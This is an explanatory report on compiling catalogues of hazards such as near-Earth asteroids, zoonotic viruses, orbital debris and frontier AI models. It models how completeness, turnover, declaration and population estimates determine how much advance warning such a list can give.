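# Cataloguing Hazards in Advance to Gain Warning Time

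## What a hazard catalogue is and how it lengthens warning

A hazard catalogue is a list of individual dangerous things, compiled before any of them does harm. The most developed one covers near-Earth asteroids. Since the late 1990s astronomers have systematically searched for them, calculated the orbit of each one they found, and checked whether it is on course to hit the Earth. Virologists have tried something similar with animal viruses that might infect people, and some policy researchers want governments to keep lists of the most capable AI models. The aim is to foresee disasters early enough to do something about them.

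### The basic terms

A road may be lined with old trees, any of which might one day fall on a car. The *hazard population* is all the things of one kind that could cause a given harm, whether or not anyone has found them. In this example, it is every tree close enough to hit the road if it fell. A *catalogue* is a list of individual members of that population, which people find by searching for them. The council can make one by sending someone to walk the road and record each tree's location and condition.

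A *registry* also lists hazards, but it relies on what their makers or owners have to declare. Governments know about most cars, for example, because the law requires owners to report them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives other examples, including registries of companies, drug manufacturers, medical devices and products that contain nuclear material. A registry misses whatever owners did not report, through ignorance or by choice, whereas a catalogue misses what the searchers could not see.

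*Completeness* is the share of the hazard population above a stated threshold that is already on the list. If the council cares only about trees taller than ten metres and has recorded 180 of an estimated 200, its completeness is 90%, even if it has not recorded a single sapling. REACH, the European Union's chemicals registry, sets its threshold by quantity, covering substances that a firm makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year. The total population is usually an estimate because it includes hazards that nobody has found yet.

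*Warning time* is the time between recognising a specific threat and the moment it does harm. For the tree, it starts when an inspector sees that the trunk is rotten, which may be years after the tree went on the list. Park and Mazanek, in *Mission Functionality for Deflecting Earth-Crossing Asteroids/Comets*, measure it from detection instead, but an asteroid can be in a catalogue for decades before anyone works out that it is going to hit, and nobody can prepare for the impact until then.

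### What an early start is worth

The value of warning time can be quantified for asteroids. An asteroid hits the Earth only if both reach the same point at the same moment, so changing the asteroid's timing is enough to prevent an impact. According to *10 Things You Should Know About Planetary Defense* (2019), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that computes asteroid orbits, the asteroid need only cross the Earth's path about ten minutes late.

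If a spacecraft pushes an asteroid forwards along its orbit, the asteroid at first runs slightly ahead of schedule. But the push also puts it on a larger orbit, which takes longer to complete, so it soon falls behind, and falls further behind with every lap. *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design* (2017) expresses the final shift as the asteroid's orbital speed times the change in the time per lap times the number of laps that remain.

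For a nearly circular orbit, let V be the orbital speed and v the small change the push makes to it.

- The orbit grows by a fraction 2v/V.
- The time for one lap grows as the size of the orbit to the power 3/2 (Kepler's third law), so each lap lengthens by a fraction 3v/V.
- Over a time t the asteroid therefore falls behind by 3vt/V, and at speed V that delay corresponds to a distance of 3vt.

The orbital speed cancels, which leaves

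$$\text{shift} \approx 3vt.$$

The more general formula that Izzo, Olympio and Yam (2009), in *Asteroid Deflection Theory*, use for elongated orbits reduces to the same thing when the orbit is a circle. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so the rule gives these figures:

| Time before impact | Shift from a push of 1 cm/s | Push needed to shift by one Earth radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 950 km | 6.7 cm/s |
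| 5 years | 4,700 km | 1.3 cm/s |
| 10 years | 9,500 km | 0.67 cm/s |
| 20 years | 19,000 km | 0.34 cm/s |

Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years before impact moves it by more than the radius of the Earth. If the same push came only one year before impact, the asteroid would still hit the Earth in most cases.

It is also roughly the most that a single spacecraft can do to a medium-sized asteroid. Estimates in the US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) imply that a five-ton craft striking at 10 km/s could change the speed of an asteroid 220 to 240 metres across by that amount. In a test, NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid moon about 150 metres across and changed the moon's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported in March 2026 that rock thrown off by the impact supplied half of the push. By the 3vt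 rule, a change of that size in an asteroid's speed around the Sun would take about 26 years to shift its position by one Earth radius.

The rule is only a first approximation. For an imaginary asteroid on an elongated orbit, Park and Mazanek calculated that the smallest sufficient push one orbit (1.84 years) before impact was 2.5 cm/s, whereas 3vt gives 3.7 cm/s. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016), a design study for a laser that would boil rock off an asteroid's surface, compares the factor of three with detailed simulations and concludes that it sometimes fails badly. The Earth's gravity also pulls passing asteroids inwards, so they must be aimed wider to miss. An asteroid approaching at 15 km/s has to be aimed about 7,900 km from the Earth's centre just to graze the surface, and the National Research Council took 15,000 km as a comfortable margin. Still, for a single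 push, doubling the time before impact roughly halves the change in speed needed.

Extra time helps a steady push even more, because the change in speed itself grows as the push continues. According to the laser study, moving a 325-metre asteroid by two Earth radii takes 2.3 newtons of thrust over 15 years, about 5 newtons over ten, or nearly 20 over five.

Engineers must design a spacecraft, build it and fly it to the asteroid before they can start to shift its path. If that takes five years, a ten-year warning leaves five years for the shift to accumulate, and a five-year warning leaves none. Each year of warning beyond the first five lets the asteroid move farther off its original path.

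What people can do therefore depends on how much warning they get. The National Research Council thought that one spacecraft, launched within six months of discovery, might divert a 100-metre asteroid with only a year or two of warning. With ten years and a crash programme of ten launches, the limit might rise to half a kilometre, and with forty years, to about three-quarters of a kilometre. A "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that hovers beside the asteroid and pulls it by gravity alone, needs decades even for asteroids of about 100 metres. When the warning is very short, people can only evacuate or take shelter.

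### From a list to a warning

A catalogue gives long warning of a particular disaster only if two things are true of the object responsible. It must be on the list, and somebody must be able to tell from its entry, early enough, that it is going to do harm. Hence

$$\text{chance of long warning} = \text{completeness} \times \text{share of listed threats that people can forecast early enough}.$$

Suppose the council has listed 90% of its tall trees, but its inspector can recognise a dangerous one two years ahead only half the time. The chance of two years' warning before the next fall is then 45%. Listing 99% of the trees would raise that chance to just under 50%, while teaching the inspector to recognise three-quarters of the dangerous ones that early would raise it to 67.5%. A long list can therefore still give poor warning, and searching for more trees is not always the best way to improve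 it.

Completeness in this relation means completeness on the date when the warning would have to begin. For an impact in 2080 and a response that needs thirty years, that is the share of the population astronomers have listed by 2050. The multiplication also assumes that the object which does the harm was as likely as any other to be on the list. If searchers tend to miss the dangerous objects in particular, the overall completeness overstates the chance that the catalogue will give warning.

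Forecasting can also be hardest where action would take the least effort. *Required deflection impulses as a function of time before impact* (2019), a study led by Sarah Greenstreet of the Asteroid Institute, simulated 10,000 asteroids on course for the Earth and calculated the push each would need 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years ahead. In *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* (2019), Lu, one of Greenstreet's co-authors, reports that some needed a push ten times larger or ten times smaller than the median. Most of the easy ones would first pass close to a planet. The planet's gravity magnifies the effect of a small push, but it magnifies a small error in the measured orbit just as much, so the impacts of these asteroids are also the hardest to predict.

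Apophis, the famous example, passes close to the Earth in 2029, and astronomers once worried that the encounter might bend its path towards a later collision. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper on the gravity tractor, estimates that a change in speed of as little as 0.00005 cm/s would have prevented this if made before 2020, compared with about 5 cm/s after the 2029 flyby, which is 100,000 times as much. By 2010, the National Research Council considered a collision so unlikely that no push appeared necessary.

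### Clearing the harmless ones

That outcome is usual because most members of a hazard population never hurt anybody. Most of the work of cataloguing is therefore finding objects and then ruling them out as threats. The estimate of the danger changes, while the asteroid's orbit stays the same.

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million near-Earth objects over 150 years and recorded three impacts, which is a chance of four in a billion per object per year. They estimated that about 22,800 real near-Earth objects are at least 140 metres across. Together, these figures imply that the chance of one hitting Earth is about 1 in 11,000 each year, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only three simulated impacts.

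By mid-2023 the catalogue held 10,502 of these objects, none of which had a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. That left about 12,300 unknown objects, with a combined chance of roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. Nugent and colleagues describe part of the impact probability as "retired". For the largest asteroids, JPL similarly credits the search with eliminating 90% of the risk of a sudden impact by an unknown one.

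The words "sudden" and "unknown" are important in that claim. If a listed asteroid had turned out to be on course to hit the Earth, the estimated danger would have gone up, but the catalogue would have been just as useful. An all-clear also lasts only as long as the forecast behind it. For an asteroid that can be a century or so, but for a tree it may be only months, because a tree that was sound in spring may have a fungus by autumn.

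### Three cases

Asteroid surveys are the model for a hazard catalogue. A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it closer to the Sun than 1.3 times the Earth-Sun distance. Observers worldwide send measurements of these objects to the Minor Planet Center, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses them to calculate orbits and look for future impacts. The US George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020.

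The second case concerns zoonotic viruses, animal viruses that can infect people, an event called spillover. *Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses* (Carroll, Watson and colleagues, 2018) set out a plan for a ten-year, $1.2 billion Global Virome Project. Its teams would sample mammals and waterfowl, identify most of the unknown viruses that might spill over, and record the host and surroundings of each. The plan built on PREDICT, a virus-hunting project of the US Agency for International Development. PREDICT's successor, DEEP VZN, was cancelled.

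AI models are the newest candidates for cataloguing. McKernon and colleagues propose that national governments should require developers to report each frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before its public release. Each entry would include the model's size, the results of any safety tests, and its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This would be a registry because it would rely on what developers declare.

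### Six conditions

Asteroids suit cataloguing unusually well, but other hazards may not. The six conditions below are a way to judge whether a hazard does. They were developed for this report and are not an established standard in astronomy, virology or AI policy.

1. **Members exist well before they do harm.** An asteroid that will strike in 2090 is in orbit today. No search, however thorough, can find a thing that has yet to come into being.

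2. **The population changes slowly.** Turnover is the rate at which old members leave a hazard population and new ones replace them. Where it is high, the list goes out of date faster than anyone can finish it, and clearing today's members says little about next year's.

3. **Searchers can find the members.** A search, or a duty to declare, has to reach a large share of the population at a bearable cost. Completeness cannot rise far otherwise.

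4. **An entry supports a forecast.** From a good set of positions, astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be decades from now. If the entries in some other list allow no such step, the chance of long warning is zero however many entries there are.

5. **People can do something with the time.** The National Research Council knew of no technology that could turn aside the very largest asteroids. Foreknowledge of one of those would be of limited use.

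6. **Listing does not itself add danger.** Pointing a telescope at an asteroid does not make it more likely to hit. Handling samples from wild animals could start the outbreak that the work is meant to prevent, and a published list of dangerous things could help somebody who wants to use one. The formula for the chance of long warning leaves this cost out, so a catalogue can score well on it and still do more harm than good.

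## Checking whether the hazard population is stable enough to list

If astronomers finished their list of dangerous asteroids today, it would still be almost correct in a thousand years, but a list of the AI models in use today would be badly out of date much sooner. The faster searchers find the members, the more turnover a catalogue can have and still be useful.

### A model of turnover

The model below is a simplified illustration. Suppose that searchers find a share s of the unlisted members each year. Turnover is m, and the population may grow at a rate g. New members start unlisted, and the list's keepers remove members that are gone.

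Let c be completeness. Searching adds s(1 − c) to it each year. Turnover and growth together take away (m + g)c, because some listed members disappear and the rest make up a smaller share of a larger population. So

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = s(1-c) - (m+g)\,c.$$

Completeness stops changing when the gains equal the losses, which happens at

$$c = \frac{s}{s+m+g}.$$

These are continuous rates, so they can be greater than 1. At a search rate of 2 a year, finding an unlisted member takes six months on average. The table uses a search rate of 0.05 throughout.

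| Population | m | g | Completeness settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Earth asteroids | 0.0000001 | 0 | 99.9998% |
| Members last one year on average | 1 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Population doubles every year | 0 | 0.69 | 6.7% |

(Doubling in a year is a continuous growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69.)

Asteroid searchers have a ceiling of practically 100% of the population, but at this search rate they need 46 years to get from nothing to 90%. If the hazards each last a year, the list comes close to its ceiling within about three years and then stalls. The fast early growth could easily mislead a funder, because the list stops growing even though nothing has gone wrong with the search.

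To hold completeness at 90%, s must be nine times as large as m + g. Searchers would have to find the average new member within six weeks for the population that lasts a year, and within about eight weeks for the one that doubles.

The model ignores the age of members. Those that do harm soon after they appear are less likely than average to be on the list, so its completeness again overstates how much warning it gives.

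### Why asteroids barely change

The figure for asteroids comes from their median lifetime near the Earth, which is about ten million years according to *No evidence for interstellar planetesimals trapped in the Solar System* (2020). Most eventually hit the Sun or a planet or leave the solar system, and new ones arrive from the main asteroid belt between Mars and Jupiter at about the same rate.

There are roughly 22,800 near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, so about one is replaced every four centuries. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 2*, estimate that 936 are wider than a kilometre. If the same fraction of these is replaced each year, one is replaced about every 10,000 years.

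The exact lifetime of these objects makes little difference to how complete a list can be. Zain (2026), in *Near-Earth asteroids in Main Belt-crossing orbits*, simulated large asteroids whose orbits cross the main belt and found median lifetimes from 0.9 million to 13 million years, depending on the size of the orbit. *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history of the Earth* (2025) gives a few tens of millions of years for those more than ten kilometres across. Even for Jupiter-family comets, which last only about 10,000 years, a list could be 99.8% complete.

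Very small asteroids may have a second source. Nesvorný and colleagues found more of them on nearly circular orbits close to the Earth's than the main belt should supply, with an excess of about 30% at a size of nine metres. They suspect the gravity of the Earth and other planets tears some large asteroids apart as they pass. But these small objects are well below the 140-metre threshold.

### Virus species and virus strains

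How fast a virus catalogue goes out of date depends on what counts as one entry. RNA viruses, such as influenza, make many errors when they copy their genome. They typically accumulate about one change a year for every thousand letters of genome, though the rate can be ten times higher or lower. Two strains that infect the same cell can also exchange stretches of genome (recombination), which can produce a new strain in a single step.

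Suppose a catalogue lists strains, and a strain counts as replaced once 1% of its genome has changed. At the typical rate of change, an entry lasts about ten years, so m is 0.1, and with a search rate of 0.05 the list settles at 33% complete. If each entry is instead an exact genome of 10,000 letters, it lasts about five weeks, and the list settles at 0.5% complete. Recombination would lower both percentages.

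A virus species lasts longer than any one variant within it, because its members can vary a good deal and still belong to it. Turnover among species depends on how often whole lineages arise and die out. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, point out that estimates of the total number of viruses leave this turnover out. A rough estimate of it is enough for a species catalogue, though, because at a search rate of 0.05 per year the catalogue can still reach 90% completeness as long as species last more than about 180 years on average.

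At the moment, the more obvious limit is how little searching has been done. Three studies of Australian waterbirds that Wille and colleagues reviewed together found 42 new virus species. On average, 80% of the species each study detected were new, although virologists had been describing poultry viruses for 90 years.

Classification also adds delay. The International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses keeps the official list of species, and the number of bird, fish and shrew viruses it had ratified by 2020 was not significantly different from the number scientists had described by 2008. One study of zoonotic risk relied on this list and so covered only 66 bird viruses, about 14% of those known.

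Old entries also go unchecked. Researchers have reported several hantaviruses in shrews only once, and Wille and colleagues found no follow-up work on which other animals carry them or how they spread. Even if these species are stable, an entry based on one report doesn't show whether the virus still circulates where it was found.

### Orbital debris, a man-made population that behaves like a natural one

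Orbital debris falls between these cases. People keep creating it, but a dead satellite or a fragment follows the laws of orbital mechanics just as an asteroid does. The US military's Space Surveillance Network tracks such objects with radars and telescopes and keeps the best-known catalogue of them, which also includes working satellites.

In November 2026 the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) put the number of regularly tracked objects at about 47,360. Using a statistical model, it estimates that 68,450 objects in orbit are larger than 10 cm. This suggests that roughly 70% of them are tracked, though the figure is approximate because some tracked objects are smaller than 10 cm. With a threshold of 1 cm, the population rises to more than 1.5 million and the tracked share falls to about 3%.

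The total also depends on who compiles the list. NASA counted 33,098 objects in the US catalogue in May 2026. ESA's total is larger, partly because ESA adds a Russian data set.

Objects in low orbit turn over far faster than asteroids. According to ESA's annual report on the space environment (2026), there were 25,060 objects below 2,000 km at the end of 2025. During that year, 4,772 were added and 1,828 fell back into the atmosphere. In the model, this makes the yearly loss rate m about 0.08 and the net growth rate g about 0.12. At a search rate of 0.05, the list would level off at only 20% of the objects.

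The real catalogue does much better because most new objects are expected. About 97% of those added in low orbit in 2025 were satellites or rocket stages, which trackers can watch for after a launch. Fragments are harder because nobody knows in advance where the pieces of an unintended breakup will go. Over the past two decades, an average of 9.8 objects a year have broken up unintentionally. After a four-tonne satellite broke up in January 2025, other tracking networks reported 67 fragments, but the US catalogue listed none of them.

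#### The 2007 anti-satellite test

The largest jump in the catalogue came when China deliberately destroyed Fengyun-1C, one of its own weather satellites, on 11 January 2007. An interceptor hit the satellite at about 9 km/s, some 850 km above the Earth. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2008) reported that the US network had catalogued 2,317 fragments by the end of the year, and that only 22 of them had fallen back to Earth. NASA estimated from radar observations that the test had also produced at least 150,000 pieces measuring a centimetre or more.

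Two years after the test, its fragments made up more than a quarter of all catalogued objects in low orbit, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News*. If the catalogue had been complete the day before the test, an addition of that size would have immediately cut its completeness to about 75%. A smooth growth rate doesn't show sudden additions like this, and the catalogue is least complete just after one.

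Trackers took years to catalogue the debris from China's 2007 anti-satellite test. Kelso's *Analysis of the 2007 Chinese ASAT Test* (2007) reports that the public received orbits for 32 pieces at first and for a large number only after about two weeks. By August, seven months after the test, the list had reached 2,087 pieces. That was about two-thirds of the 3,037 that SpacePolicyOnline's *Debris from Chinese ASAT Test Now More Than 3,000 pieces* reported in 2010.

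Although new debris can appear suddenly, a fragment's entry on the list stays useful for a long time because the air at this height is so thin that it hardly slows anything down. CelesTrak's *Chinese ASAT Test* predicted that 79% of the pieces would still be in orbit a century later.

Even if launches stopped, the debris population would keep growing, because break-ups add fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them (ESA, 2025). Limiting what people put into orbit would slow turnover but would not bring g down to zero.

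#### The 2009 collision

Two years after the Chinese test, two satellites that were both in the catalogue collided over Siberia. Iridium 33 was a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251 was a Russian one that had been dead for years. The collision, on 10 February 2009, was the first known between two satellites. By late August the US network had listed 1,366 pieces of debris from it.

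Both satellites were on the list, and a public service called SOCRATES had predicted that they would pass close to each other, using the rough orbits that the US government published. Kelso's *Analysis of the Iridium 33-Cosmos 2251 Collision* reviews the service's 14 reports from the week before the collision. Every report included the encounter at almost exactly the right time, with predicted distances between 117 metres and 1.8 km. The last one gave a distance of 584 metres and ranked the encounter 152nd among the week's more than 11,000 close approaches. About a thousand of those involved Iridium's satellites, so the company had no good reason to pick out this one.

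The US military had much more accurate orbital data, but it did not share the data with Iridium. It also did not know that Iridium 33 had fired a thruster twice on the morning of the collision to raise its orbit by about eight metres, a routine correction that put it on a collision course with Cosmos 2251. Shepperd explains in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* that operators had no way to tell the military about such plans, and that its sensors needed more than a few hours to detect the change.

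Shepperd, who works at Iridium, later replayed the data. The military's information from the day before, without the planned correction, gave a practically zero chance of collision. Adding Iridium's own orbit data and the planned correction raised the chance to about 3%, using the cautious error margins the company used by default. Iridium now acts when the chance reaches 1 in 10,000. By that standard, it would have rejected the plan, and it could still have moved the satellite about an hour before the crash.

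The catalogue listed the relevant objects, but the warning failed because one of them had changed orbit without the catalogue's keeper knowing. Even when the same hazards remain in a population, their details can change. Asteroids don't manoeuvre, so an old orbit is still a good starting point for a forecast, but a working satellite's entry can be wrong within hours. Since 2009 Iridium has sent the military its planned manoeuvres, and the military has sent back details of any object those manoeuvres might bring too close.

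### Search and declaration

The makers of a hazard often know about it before anybody else could find it, so a registry can keep up with a population that would defeat any search. Suppose that makers declare a share d of new members as soon as they come into being. Search then has to find only the remainder, and completeness settles at

$$c = d + (1-d)\,\frac{s}{s+m+g}.$$

For the population whose members last a year, search alone produced a catalogue that was 4.8% complete. If makers also declare 90% of new members, completeness rises to 90.5%, and it would stay above 90% however fast the population changed. This is the main attraction of a registry for AI models.

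The weakness is in the second term, because completeness is still only 4.8% among undeclared members. If those members are the most dangerous, 4.8% is the figure that matters. An owner who chooses not to declare a hazard may also make it harder to find, which would lower s.

Late reports matter too when members do not last long. If members last a year on average and every owner reports after three months, the registry can never hold more than 78% of the current population, even if every owner obeys the law. For satellites, a UN treaty requires states to keep registries and send the UN information about their space objects. ESA finds that the delay between launch and registration has been shrinking. But when one rocket carries many satellites for different owners, trackers can take months to work out which is which, and may never identify some of them.

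Declaration also requires someone to know about the hazard. China knew that it had destroyed a satellite, but not where each fragment went. A programmer who leaves a security flaw in software usually doesn't know it is there. People still have to search for such hazards, even though they are man-made. Tracking is enough for a dead satellite like Cosmos 2251, because there are no plans for an operator to report, but a working satellite needs both tracking and declaration.

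Some owners disclose that a satellite exists but withhold its orbit, which would help other operators avoid it. NASA's table of launches from May 2025 to April 2026 lists a few government satellites without orbits, including the American USA 555 and the Israeli Ofeq 19.

### Hazards that respond to being listed

Listing an asteroid doesn't change its orbit, so it is reasonable to judge undiscovered asteroids by those already found. Nugent and colleagues compared estimates of how often asteroids of at least 140 metres hit the Earth. A 1958 estimate of about 1 in 22,000 a year is close to the 1 in 25,000 in two studies from the 2020s, although one estimate made between those dates was about ten times higher. They infer that undiscovered asteroids probably have much the same kinds of orbits as known ones. Objects from other star systems may be an exception.

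This reasoning fails when whoever controls the hazard wants to keep it off the list. A chemical importer just above the EU's one-tonne threshold might cut its purchases or divide them between two companies. An AI developer might stop training a model just below the compute threshold for reporting. In both cases the entry disappears but most of the danger remains. Such evasion is most likely when the rule is public, being listed is burdensome and a small change is enough to avoid it.

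The keeper of a list can look for signs of evasion. One is an unusual number of cases just below the threshold. Another is a difference between the hazards on the list and those discovered by accident. If the two groups look alike, evasion is less of a worry, though well-hidden hazards might not appear in either.

Listing can also prompt owners to remove hazards. Someone who learns that the council has recorded a rotten tree in their garden may have it felled, because it would now be hard to plead ignorance if it fell on a car. The entry disappears in this case too, but because the danger is gone. Someone therefore needs to check what happened to the hazards that left the list before treating a shorter list as good news.

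Viruses do not react to a database, although they may evolve to escape a vaccine developed from one. Satellite operators do react, and a collision warning is meant to make them change course. If two operators both move their satellites without telling each other, they could steer into a new collision. Shepperd concludes that two manoeuvrable satellites can avoid this only if each operator has the other's data.

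## Setting a threshold and estimating how many hazards exist

To say that a catalogue of hazards is 90% complete, its compilers have to know which hazards count and how many of them exist, including those nobody has found. The US Congress has twice set a size threshold for asteroids, but astronomers still disagree about how many meet it.

### Why one kilometre, and then 140 metres

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. An asteroid that large could cause a global catastrophe wherever it landed. Astronomers then knew of about 200, some 20% of the total, according to JPL asteroid specialist Paul Chodas (cited in Astronomy, 2025). SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids* reports that NASA later met the goal.

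Smaller asteroids do less damage, but there are far more of them. The model by Nesvorný and colleagues includes 936 near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre and 12 million wider than nine metres. A lower size threshold therefore covers more of the danger but makes the search much longer. In August 2002 NASA asked a team of scientists whether to search for smaller asteroids too, according to its *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing Search and Characterization of NEOs* (2017). When the team reported a year later, astronomers had found about 60% of the largest objects, according to a NASA statement carried by Universe Today.

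The team chose a threshold of 140 metres, and the 2017 update came to a similar conclusion, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New report assesses status of detecting near-Earth asteroids*. In the update, Stokes and colleagues start by arguing that the next search should remove 90% of the risk of a surprise impact by a hazardous object less than a kilometre across. That would also deal with almost all the remaining risk of a global catastrophe.

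In 2005 Congress wrote the 140-metre threshold into the George E. Brown Act. The law's goal of 90% is "based on statistically predicted populations", according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. NASA's progress therefore depends on an estimate of the population as well as on discoveries, and a new estimate can change how many objects NASA must find to reach the goal. NASA missed the 2020 deadline on any estimate, and Congress said so in a 2022 law, also on govinfo.

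### Turning brightness into size

The law sets its threshold in metres, but a telescope working in visible light measures an asteroid's brightness rather than its width. Astronomers use that brightness and the asteroid's distance to calculate its absolute magnitude, H, which is how bright it would look at a standard distance from the Sun and the observer. A larger H means a fainter object, and a difference of five in H corresponds to a factor of 100 in brightness.

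To get from H to a diameter, astronomers also need the albedo, the share of sunlight that the surface reflects. The amount of reflected light grows in proportion to the albedo and to the square of the diameter. This leads to the formula

$$D = \frac{1329}{\sqrt{\text{albedo}}} \times 10^{-H/5}\ \text{km}.$$

The albedos of near-Earth asteroids range from about 2% to 60%, and most have not been measured. The usual assumption is 14%, which makes H = 22 equivalent to a diameter of 140 metres and H = 17.75 to one kilometre. The table gives the results for other surfaces.

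| Surface | Albedo | Diameter at H = 22 | H of a 140-metre asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.40 | 84 m | 20.9 |
| Typical | 0.14 | 141 m | 22.0 |
| Dark | 0.05 | 237 m | 23.1 |
| Very dark | 0.03 | 305 m | 23.7 |

A dark asteroid 200 metres across has an H of about 22.4, so a count limited to objects brighter than H = 22 omits it, even though it is well above the legal size threshold. At H = 22, a dark asteroid has nearly five times the volume of a typical one and would hit with nearly five times the energy if density and speed were the same.

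Nugent and colleagues compared a population model built on H alone with one that also included diameters. The two gave close to the same rate of impacts on the Earth, so using H alone seems safe for estimating how often asteroids hit. It is less safe for estimating how many asteroids exceed a given diameter. Harris and Chodas, in *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* (2021), found that small uncertainties in the mix of albedos substantially change that estimated number, which they consider much less certain than the number above a given brightness.

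Surveys also overrepresent objects with bright surfaces, which are easier to see. In *Probing the Taxonomic Diversity of the Small Near-Earth Object Population* (2026), López-Oquendo, Trilling and colleagues used infrared colours to classify 122 recently discovered objects between about 5 and 150 metres across. Pale, stony objects and a group made up mainly of dark, carbon-rich ones were almost equally common in the sample, but the dark group dominated after the team corrected for what surveys tend to miss.

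### Counting what nobody has seen

Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a new catch is marked. For asteroids, being in the catalogue takes the place of the mark.

Suppose astronomers have listed 10,000 asteroids above some size. This season a telescope sees 200, of which 80 are already on the list. The re-detection ratio, the share of objects seen that were already in the catalogue, is 80/200, or 40%. If the 200 are a fair sample of the population, then the list contains about 40% of the whole population too, and the total is

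$$N \approx \frac{10{,}000}{0.40} = 25{,}000.$$

About 15,000 asteroids are therefore still missing from the catalogue. With a sample of 200, random sampling error alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of about 21,000 to 30,000.

The weak point is the assumption that the sample is fair. Some asteroids often pass close to the Earth on the night side, where telescopes can see them well, and others rarely do. An asteroid that was easy to find last year tends to be easy to find this year, so it turns up among the repeats more often than it would in a fair sample. The next example again has 25,000 asteroids, of which astronomers have listed 10,000, but half are easy to see and half are hard.

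| | Exist | Already listed | Seen this season | Seen and already listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 12,500 | 8,750 | 180 | 126 |
| Hard to see | 12,500 | 1,250 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 25,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 128 |

The re-detection ratio is now 64%, which gives an estimated population of only about 15,600. The list looks nearly two-thirds complete but is actually 40% complete, and most of the missing objects are the kind the telescope is worst at finding.

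*Near-Earth-object survey progress and population of small near-Earth asteroids* (Harris, 2014) describes the remedy. Astronomers run a computer simulation of a survey on an artificial population of asteroids with realistic orbits. They know how many artificial asteroids there are, so they can find the completeness that corresponds to each re-detection ratio. In the example above, a ratio of 64% would correspond to a completeness of 40%. After checking the simulation against real re-detections of larger asteroids, they can extend it to sizes so small that a survey re-detects hardly any.

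The corrections can be very large. Harris calculated that surveys detect slow ten-metre asteroids, which approach the Earth at less than 2.5 km/s, nearly 1,000 times more efficiently than ten-metre asteroids in general. At least a couple of the slow objects astronomers had found were actually spent rockets.

Harris and Chodas tested how much their population estimate depends on the details of the simulation. When they replaced its orbits with a newer, substantially different set, the estimate hardly changed. They also analysed four surveys separately and found no significant differences. This is good evidence that the method isn't sensitive to the characteristics of one telescope, but weaker evidence against a blind spot that all four share, since they all observe from the ground and none can see much of the sky near the Sun.

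#### A rounding error

The same paper corrects a mistake in Harris's earlier estimates. The Minor Planet Center, which keeps the catalogue, had rounded H to one decimal place, while Harris sorted asteroids into groups with edges at whole and half magnitudes. An asteroid with an H of 21.96, for example, was rounded to 22.0 and put in the wrong group. The rounding in effect shifted every edge by 0.05 magnitudes, or about 2% in diameter.

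Harris and Chodas solved the problem by putting the edges at 0.25 and 0.75. Values rounded to one decimal place never fall on these edges, and everything from 22.15 to 22.25 rounds to 22.2, which is on the correct side. Nesvorný and colleagues handled the same problem by randomly adding or subtracting 0.001. The error was small but went unnoticed in published estimates for years, and anyone who counts the members of a list above a sharp threshold could make the same error.

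#### Measuring what a telescope misses

Nesvorný and colleagues estimated the population without relying on repeats. They used about 224,000 usable sets of images taken between 2013 and 2022 by one telescope of the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona. For each set, they knew which catalogued asteroids should have been in view and which of those the survey's software had detected. The fraction detected gave the chance of detection. They calculated it separately for each night, because the weather changes, and reduced it for fast-moving asteroids, which leave faint streaks.

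If a telescope had a 25% chance of detecting each asteroid of a certain kind during the survey and it detected 100, then about 400 exist. The team combined these detection probabilities with models of how asteroids travel from the main belt to the region near Earth, and adjusted the simulated population until the simulated detections matched the real ones.

For asteroids wider than a kilometre, this method gave an estimate of 936, plus or minus 29. Harris and Chodas had estimated 940, plus or minus 10. The two estimates almost match for these large asteroids, nearly all of which astronomers have already found. For objects down to about nine metres, of which astronomers have found only a tiny fraction, the estimate by Nesvorný and colleagues is about a third of the one by Harris and Chodas.

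Fireballs provide a separate check at small sizes, because sensors record how often objects hit the atmosphere. The lower count implies that an object of at least nine metres hits about once every 29 years, which is near the low end of the rates that fireballs suggest. Allowing for large asteroids that break up near planets shortens the interval to about 17 years, which fits better.

### How complete is the asteroid list?

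For objects over 140 metres, Nugent and colleagues compared estimates of 38%, 47% and 55%. They averaged these to get the figure of 22,800 objects used earlier. Applying each estimate to the 10,502 objects listed in mid-2023 gives the following results.

| Estimated completeness | Total population | Still to find | Listed objects needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 27,600 | 17,100 | 24,900 |
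| 47% | 22,300 | 11,800 | 20,100 |
| 55% | 19,100 | 8,600 | 17,200 |

The number still to find differs by a factor of two between the first row and the last, and the number needed to satisfy the law differs by about 7,700. At the recent pace of roughly 400 discoveries a year above this size, finding that many would take nearly twenty years.

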